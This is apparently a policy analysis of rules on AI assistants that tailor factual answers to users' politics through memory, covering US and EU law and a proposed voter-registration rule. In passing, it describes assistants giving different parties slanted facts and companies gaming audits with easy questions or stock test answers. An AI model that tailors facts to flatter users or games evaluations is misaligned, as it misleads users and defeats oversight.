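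The comment period ended on July 31, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposed policy statement. A final version would explain how the FTC intends to use Section 5 but would not create new legal duties. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as the agency's least binding tool. The practical threat to companies is Section 5 itself, which lets the FTC investigate or sue them for deception whether or not it finishes the statement.

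### What the government can demand as a customer

The government has more freedom when it buys AI. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on July 23, 2025, bars agencies from buying models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideology. It names ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory and unconscious bias. The White House budget office followed with memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. According to MeriTalk, agencies had until early March 2026 to ensure that their AI was "truthful" and didn't favour ideological dogmas.

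A regulation proposed on June 17, 2026 would write these principles into federal contracts. Under its main clause, which Szóka and colleagues reproduce, a language model would have to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It would also have to be neutral and nonpartisan, and the contractor could not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs. The executive order allows companies to meet some of its requirements by disclosing their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

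The Constitution lets the government set more requirements for AI models it buys, because a buyer can choose what it pays for. An agency can order a leaflet that encourages vaccination without also ordering one that argues against it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation consider the FTC's proposal unconstitutional, but even they accept that Executive Order 14319 may be lawful for models the government buys.

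That power has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify the model it receives but probably can't dictate how the company's assistant answers everyone else. The company might still apply the federal standard to all customers if that were cheaper than maintaining two versions.

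The FTC also couldn't easily base a deceptive advertising case on a contract promise. Szóka and colleagues argue that the agency normally presumes an advertising claim matters to consumers because the company chose to make it. A promise of neutrality that the government required as a condition of a contract doesn't support that presumption.

None of this requires consistency between users. A model could satisfy the clause while giving a Democratic and a Republican civil servant different facts, as long as both answers were truthful. The ban on partisan judgements covers only what a contractor does intentionally, so it would not cover most of the accidental effects of memory.

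### A draft bill with political audits

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released the "Trump America AI Act". It would require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to undergo annual independent audits for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation (Fox Rothschild, *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation*, 2026). It would also write the neutrality rules for federal purchases into law.

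Blackburn's proposal, which news coverage called a bill, was a discussion draft that she hadn't yet introduced in the Senate, according to Mollenkamp's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. No committee had considered it. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current two-year term ends, will have to start again.

This proposal could come closer to requiring consistency across users than anything else in American policy, depending on how auditors read it. "Discrimination based on political affiliation" could describe an assistant that gives Republicans and Democrats different facts. But a summary from Senator Blackburn's office says the audits respond to bias against "conservative figures", which suggests that they would examine how a model describes politicians. An assistant could pass such an audit by describing every senator fairly on average, even if each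 user read a kinder account of their own party's senators.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria used by their recommender systems, the software that suggests or ranks information, and any options users have for changing those criteria. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour.

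Under Article 38, if a Democrat and a Republican both chose the version without profiling and typed the same words, their politics should no longer affect the results. But companies don't have to make this version the default, and someone who likes answers that fit their views has no reason to choose it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had turned profiling off.

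The law also applies more clearly to the links an assistant suggests than to the sentences it writes. An assistant that suggests five news sites is recommending them much as a search engine does, but one that leaves consumer prices out of a paragraph about tariffs isn't obviously ranking or suggesting anything. Turning off memory might not end profiling, since the assistant may still have the user's name and rough location.

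The largest services have further duties that don't depend on this definition. Every year they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

A company could reasonably treat partisan differences in its assistant's answers as a risk to civic discourse, but the law doesn't require it to measure them. The yearly audit checks whether the company has met its legal duties, so it might not compare the answers different users get.

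Article 40 lets approved researchers request a large service's internal data to study systemic risks, which might include existing test results. It is less clear whether they could make a company run a new test, such as asking its assistant the same question with each of 100,000 users' memories. The Commission is better placed to try, because Article 72 lets it order access to a company's databases and algorithms and demand explanations of them.

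### Which assistants does it cover?

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated. These duties most clearly cover assistants built into a designated service. Google Search (which includes AI Overviews), Bing and X have all been designated since 2023. In 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about the risks that generative AI in Bing posed to elections. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's use of Grok.

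It is less certain whether these duties apply to standalone assistants. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it, and had designated no standalone assistant. The duties begin four months after a company learns of its designation, and the Commission publishes a list of designated services.

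Lawyers can disagree about whether ChatGPT belongs on that list. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits that definition when it searches the web but not when it answers entirely from its training, so a designation limited to search could leave out some answers about public affairs.

### The AI Act

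The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly, but very little of it concerns the facts in an answer. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies don't have to tell users that an answer draws on their history.

Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company that deliberately used people's political views to trick them into not voting might break this rule. The shift of 0.10 standard deviations in the Princeton audit would fall far short of a violation.

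The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote. A general assistant isn't made for that purpose, even if its answers have some influence. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to society as a whole. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should examine. This means testing how well a model could manipulate large numbers of people, but such tests don't measure whether its ordinary answers vary with the user's political party.

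### Germany's rules for media intermediaries

The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among Germany's states, has regulated "media intermediaries" since November 2020. These are services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other organizations' journalism. Those with more than a million monthly users in Germany must publish the main criteria they use to select, present and weight content, and explain in plain language how their algorithms work.

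They also may not discriminate against news outlets whose visibility they strongly influence. An intermediary breaks this rule if it systematically departs from its own criteria without good reason in a way that helps or hurts an outlet, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder one.

An assistant may fall outside these rules because the treaty's definition excludes services that combine other people's journalism into a single product of their own. An assistant arguably does that when it writes an answer, though a list of links below the answer looks more like the work of an intermediary.

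Even where the treaty applies, its ban on discrimination protects publishers rather than readers. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. If it cites a left-leaning newspaper to 60% of left-wing users and no right-wing users, the paper reaches 30% of all users, the same share as if the assistant cited it to 30% of each group. The newspaper would have little to complain about in either case, but in the first, right-wing users would never see its reporting in the assistant's answers.

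## Which disclosure and consistency rules would be feasible?

Legislators could require AI companies to disclose personalization, let users switch it off, publish figures on how much answers differ between users, and cooperate with outside auditors. The European Union could adopt all four rules. American courts would probably accept the disclosure rule and might accept the others. A duty to give everyone the same few civic facts would be easy to test but legally riskier in the United States. A general duty of factual consistency is unworkable because nobody could say in advance which answers would violate it.

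| What the company must do | How outsiders detect a breach | Cost to privacy and usefulness | Easiest way to game it | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark answers that used data about the user | Test accounts | Small | Put the notice on every answer | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Offer each answer without personalization | Test accounts | Small, since users choose | Hide the option or make it worse | Uncertain | Lawful; large platforms have a similar duty |
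| Publish excess divergence and party gaps | Repeat the measurement | The company might infer users' politics | Choose easy questions | Uncertain | Lawful |
| Run a regulator's tests and admit researchers | Compare with a field audit | Conversations could leak | Delay, or prepare stock answers | Uncertain; safer if only totals leave the company | Lawful; some powers exist |
| Keep narrow civic facts the same for everyone | Compare answers with official records | Small | Refuse to answer | Doubtful | Probably lawful, with new legislation |
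| Keep all facts the same for everyone | No agreed method | Large | Give vague answers | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably disproportionate |

### Do people act on disclosures?

Labels on AI content have modest effects that aren't always useful. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The AI label lowered trust in both true and false headlines, but only a third as much as a "false" label did. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans short arguments for a policy. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference.

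Neither study tested a notice about personalization. Such a notice might work better because it would give readers a specific reason to check an answer elsewhere, but that is a guess.

Very few people use a control that they have to find for themselves. In 2016, Twitter said that only 2% of users had turned off its new algorithmic timeline (Statt, *Twitter says barely anyone disables its algorithmic timeline*). In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) studied internal documents from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok and found that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety features such as screen-time tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would ignore an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's managers initially limited how well new screen-time tools could work by requiring that they cut use of the app by no more than 5%.

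Low take-up doesn't prove that people like personalization. People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* reports a 2024 survey by a campaign group. Saying yes in a poll takes little effort, but some of the gap between that 61% and the 2% take-up is probably because people can't find the options or don't know about them. Nobody seems to have good European figures. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026) points out that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to find out how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

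A direct question gets more people to act. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and early counts suggested that about a quarter of users or fewer agreed. But users who refused gave up almost nothing, whereas people who switch off an assistant's memory lose something they may value.

Australia is about to try a similar prompt for social media. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, and Smalley's (2026) *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* reports that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds. Under the government's plan, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms would notify every new and existing user and offer a choice of default feed. *Digital Duty of Care*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons,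 notes that the draft law didn't contain this requirement and that the government would apparently introduce it through a ministerial power. The results should give much better evidence than the 2% figure from Twitter.

A control changes answers only for the people who use it, so its effect depends on take-up. The Princeton audit implies that answers to Democrats and Republicans differ in slant by about 0.20 standard deviations. If 2% of each party switched off personalization, which is a typical rate, and this removed the whole effect for them, the gap would fall to 0.196. If half did, it would fall to 0.10.

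### A notice and an off switch

The least intrusive rule would require a short notice, such as "This answer used your earlier conversations", with a link to the memories involved. The link is better than printing the memories under the answer, where anyone looking at the screen could read about the user's illness or debts.

The duty to disclose should depend on what the product adds to the prompt, which the company can log, rather than on whether the memory changed the answer, which nobody can tell from one answer. An auditor could then plant a memory in a test account, ask a related question and check for the notice. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* similarly says that an undercover researcher could find out within an afternoon whether Australia's prompts to users appear on time.

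A company could defeat the rule by putting a vague notice on every answer, even those that used no personal data, until people stopped reading it. The law would therefore have to ban unnecessary notices as well as missing ones. If the product adds memories to nearly every prompt, even accurate notices would appear so often that people would ignore them. It might be better to show them only on answers about public affairs.

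New York's rule on personalized prices is the closest American precedent. A shop that uses a customer's data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The National Retail Federation sued to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces Judge Jed Rakoff's reasons for rejecting the challenge. He considered the statement factual because shops must display it only when it is true. Retailers argued that it makes algorithms sound dangerous, but Rakoff considered this speculation, and they remain free to explain why they think such pricing is good for shoppers. He added that the lenient *Zauderer* test covers rules that give consumers important information, even if no advert has misled them.

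The case is on appeal, and in the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026), the retailers argue that the lenient test shouldn't apply. The privacy group EPIC (2026) has filed a brief supporting the state. Even if New York wins, an AI company could argue that an answer about tariffs, unlike a price, isn't commercial speech. The state could reply that the notice describes the company's product and doesn't change the answer. The state's argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the question.

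The second option is a button that shows the answer without personalization. The company would have to leave out memory, custom instructions, name and location, except where the question needs one of them, as "Who is on my ballot?" needs an address. The button would inconvenience users little, because they could return to the personalized answer at once. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, warned that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch off its recommendations and that they become less satisfied, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. Lower engagement mainly hurts Instagram, but lower satisfaction would matter if an assistant had to remove personalization from every answer.

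The button could be worthwhile even if only 2% of users pressed it, because journalists and curious users could compare the two versions and publish what they found. They would need to press it several times, since answers also vary by chance.

Meta's dispute with the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom suggests how companies could game this control. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, as EU law requires, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid the option behind a logo and that users who chose it lost direct access to their messages. An Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to stop the apps from returning users to the profiled feed.

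Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months, then made them in about three. Fabbri reports that about 4% of users were still waiting for them in mid-March. On appeal, the judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta earns in less than an hour. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Australia's new law has a stronger deterrent, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

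A rule for assistants would need to require that the unpersonalized answer come from the same model as the personalized one, at the same speed and with the same tools. It would also have to define what turning personalization off means. European data protection authorities drafted guidelines under which platforms would stop collecting data for profiling while a user has the unprofiled option on. Meta objects that no existing law requires this. An assistant could ignore its memories for one answer but still store the question for later, so the notice should state whether the assistant stores the question.

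An off switch for personalization is easier to defend in Europe than in the United States because it extends a choice that the Digital Services Act already gives users of the largest platforms. An American company could object that the government was making it write a second answer, although many companies already let users turn memory off.

### Published figures and outside audits

A reporting rule would require each company to publish its noise floor, its excess divergence, and the gaps between parties in omissions and errors. The rule would have to specify the test questions and the measure, because otherwise a company could test its assistant only on easy questions, such as the names of capital cities, and report high consistency.

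Europe's yearly risk assessments show how disclosure rules can fall short. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta and TikTok mostly list safety features in their reports without explaining how well the features work, even though lawsuits revealed that both companies had detailed internal data on this. Requiring companies to publish a number would make such omissions harder.

Independent audits would let outsiders check the number. The company would run a regulator's questions with a random sample of users' memories and allow researchers to conduct field audits. The rules would also need to specify these duties in detail. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of audits under the Digital Services Act, found that auditors checked platforms' recommendation controls in varying ways and overlooked how people experience them. Confirming that a menu option exists tells an auditor little about whether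 users can find it.

Companies can also obstruct researchers. Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers proper access even to public data. Conversations with an assistant are private, so disputes over access to them would be harder to resolve. The law should at least stop companies from banning or suing researchers who use test accounts or collect answers from consenting volunteers.

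The main drawback of audits is the loss of privacy, which in the United States is linked to the legal risk. New York City required delivery apps to share customers' data with the restaurants that filled their orders, and a federal appeals court held that this violated the First Amendment, according to Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*. An audit differs because the data would go to an independent examiner rather than another business. Still, a rule that kept conversations on the company's computers and let only totals leave would be safer for users and easier to defend in court.

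### Where opposed camps agree

Groups with very different politics want more disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy and suggest alternatives in the same comment. They divide transparency rules into three categories by how courts treat them. Courts are most lenient towards disclosures within a broader scheme that isn't mainly about speech, apply *Zauderer* to factual statements about a product, and are strictest when a requirement is bound up with protected expression.

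The safest of their suggestions is a model card, a standard summary of technical facts, like a nutrition label. Many developers already publish one, though the contents vary. They also suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. Companies have already written the prompts, so publishing them wouldn't require any new statement about the companies' beliefs.

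The three groups are more cautious about compulsory test results. Researchers have found that many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to measure, so the groups think a mandate today would probably raise First Amendment problems. For now, they prefer using tests to check companies' voluntary claims.

Burtell and Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, start from a different complaint, that AI models lean left and the public can't see why. *AI Transparency* (2026) asks Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" covering training objectives, intended values and how the model should handle different kinds of content. Developers would also disclose safety plans, critical security incidents, and the methods and results of tests for neutrality, truth-seeking and sycophancy. The law would protect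 employees who report violations. Burtell and Mahmood expect customers to leave companies whose politics they dislike, and courts to use the disclosures in negligence or defamation cases.

Burtell and Mahmood and the civil-liberties groups agree that the government shouldn't choose an assistant's values, which Burtell and Mahmood describe as dictating where companies set "the ideological dial". Both camps also want the public to see the instructions that companies give their models. They disagree about documents that don't exist yet. A law that made a company describe its "intended values" might be the kind of compelled statement of belief that the civil-liberties groups oppose, and those groups don't think the test results are ready.

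Publishing system prompts is therefore the most promising common ground. Readers could see whether a company tells its model to use memory only to choose examples or also to decide what to emphasize. But studies have reached different conclusions about how reliably models follow such instructions, and a company could train a model to tailor its emphasis and then publish a prompt that doesn't mention it. Neither side proposes measuring whether different users get different facts. The sycophancy tests that Burtell and Mahmood want come closest, and adding one that varies which political party the model remembers the user supporting would be a small change.

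### From civic facts to all facts

A consistency rule for a narrow set of civic facts would go beyond disclosure by limiting what an answer may contain. It could cover election dates, voting procedures, certified results and official statistics. AI companies would lose little, because few people want these facts personalized.

Official statistics need a weaker version of the duty. A regulator can check that an assistant which quotes the unemployment rate gives everyone the current figure. Requiring the assistant to mention unemployment in an answer about the economy is harder, because the regulator would have to decide what is relevant. The agency that produces the figures may also come under pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Making every assistant repeat official figures would give politicians another reason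 to interfere with those figures, so assistants should be free to add that experts dispute a number.

American courts would examine any such duty closely. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law that barred landlords from using certain software recommendations to set rents. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software wrote them, and thought the ban would probably fail the stricter test that applies to restrictions. She called it a "close call". Answers about public affairs would probably get more protection than advice on rents.

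A company could instead advertise that its assistant gives everyone the same civic facts, and the FTC could enforce that promise. Government buyers could also require this of the assistants they pay for. Neither approach would bind a company that made no such promise and didn't sell to the government.

A general duty would extend the same demand to every question. To enforce it, a regulator would have to decide which facts belong in an answer about tariffs, policing or abortion, and companies would have good reason to make their answers short and vague. Such a duty would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. European law allows proportionate restrictions on freedom of expression, but it would be hard to call this one proportionate while the measured differences are so small. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) observes that lawmakers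 didn't design any of the EU's current rules with chatbots' influence on political opinions in mind. It recommends paying more attention to competition and product design, and doesn't propose a general duty.

### A rule for voter registration deadlines

Registration deadlines are a good first case for a narrow duty, because each state has an official answer. Texas closes registration 30 days before an election. Iowa closes it 15 days before, but residents can still register at the polls on election day. North Dakota has no voter registration at all. An American rule could look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

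1. The rule covers assistants with at least ten million monthly users in the United States, and any question about when a person can register to vote in a federal election.
2. Each state's election office publishes a file with the deadline for every method of registration, including whether a posted form must arrive by that date or only bear its postmark. This file is the reference source.
3. Answers may differ by state, by method and by legal circumstances, such as living abroad. They may be in any language, length or tone, but the dates can't change with the language, or with the user's name, party or earlier conversations. If the assistant doesn't know the user's state, it must ask. If it relies on the user's location, it must name the state it assumed.
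4. Before each federal election, the company asks several versions of the question with the memories of 100,000 randomly chosen users, half in English and half in Spanish. It then runs the test twice more on 50,000 users, adding a memory that the user is a Democrat in one run and a Republican in the other. Software compares the dates with the states' files, and volunteers check a sample of answers in the real product.
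5. No more than one answer in 1,000 may have a wrong or missing date. The error rates for the two languages, or the two parties, may differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points.
6. The company has 24 hours to correct an error. It must also contact users who received a wrong date, if they still have time to register. Fines apply only if it misses the 24 hours or fails two tests in a row.

The tolerance has to allow for chance. A company exactly at the limit would average 100 errors in 100,000 answers, but would make more than 116 about one time in 20 by chance. A regulator could therefore act at 117 errors. That threshold would still catch an error affecting only one small state. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the population, so a wrong date for everyone there would produce about 170 errors. With 50,000 answers in each group, the margin of error on a gap between languages would be about 0.04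 percentage points, below the limit of 0.1.

One error in 1,000 may still be too many, because if a million people asked, a thousand would get a wrong answer. Giving someone a date that is too late, or telling them registration has closed when it hasn't, can keep them from voting, while a date that is a week too early usually does no harm. The regulator could therefore set a stricter limit for the more harmful mistakes.

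Compliance would be easy. The product could take the date from the state's file and display it in a box that the model doesn't write, much as Claude's voting banner works now. Text below the box would still count as an error if it contradicted the date. The rule could also accept a direct link to the state's website, since a company might prefer to send everyone there, but not a bare refusal. The rule is meant to encourage companies to prepare a stock answer for this question, though doing so for a test would be cheating on most others.

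The legal case for regulating answers about voting rules is also stronger than for other facts. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. An assistant's mistakes aren't intentional, so the company could argue that the Court's statement doesn't cover them. Giving the company a chance to correct errors before any fine would make the rule easier to defend.

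### Why the same rule fails for "Is the border secure?"

The first difficulty is scope, because "secure" has no agreed meaning. The Secure Fence Act of 2006 defined "operational control" of the border as preventing all unlawful entries, so a single one would break the standard. Other people mean that crossings have fallen, that agents stop most drugs, or that officials process asylum claims in an orderly way. An assistant could accurately say that the border is secure under one definition and that it isn't under another.

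No reference file could settle what a fall in Border Patrol arrests means. The Border Patrol publishes how many people its agents arrest, but the number who get past them is an estimate. A fall in arrests could mean that fewer people tried to cross or that agents caught a smaller share. The government that publishes the figures also wants credit for them.

Deciding which variation to permit is just as hard. A rancher in southern Arizona and a teacher in Maine who ask about the border could reasonably get different examples, and the teacher might even mean the Canadian border. But much of the slant in such an answer comes from its examples. If the rancher reads about break-ins and the teacher reads about falling arrests, they may form opposite impressions even though every statement is true.

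A test that counts errors would miss differences in which true facts each user gets. Suppose auditors agree on eight relevant facts and a normal answer has room for four, which can be chosen in 70 ways. Two answers picked at random would share two facts on average, but two users could get answers with no facts in common. The regulator could limit the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' chances of seeing each fact, but the result would depend on who chose the eight facts.

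The rule's remedy would do the most damage. A company can correct an answer about registration by replacing a date, but to correct this answer, officials would have to tell the company to add facts, rearrange them or give a different verdict on the government's own performance. A court would almost certainly strike down such an order, and a company that feared one might stop answering.

Smaller questions about the border, such as "How many people did the Border Patrol arrest at the southern border last month?", can still pass because an assistant can give everyone the same official figure. For the larger question, a published audit could report how often each party's supporters received each of the eight facts. Readers could then judge the gap, and no answer would count as a breach.
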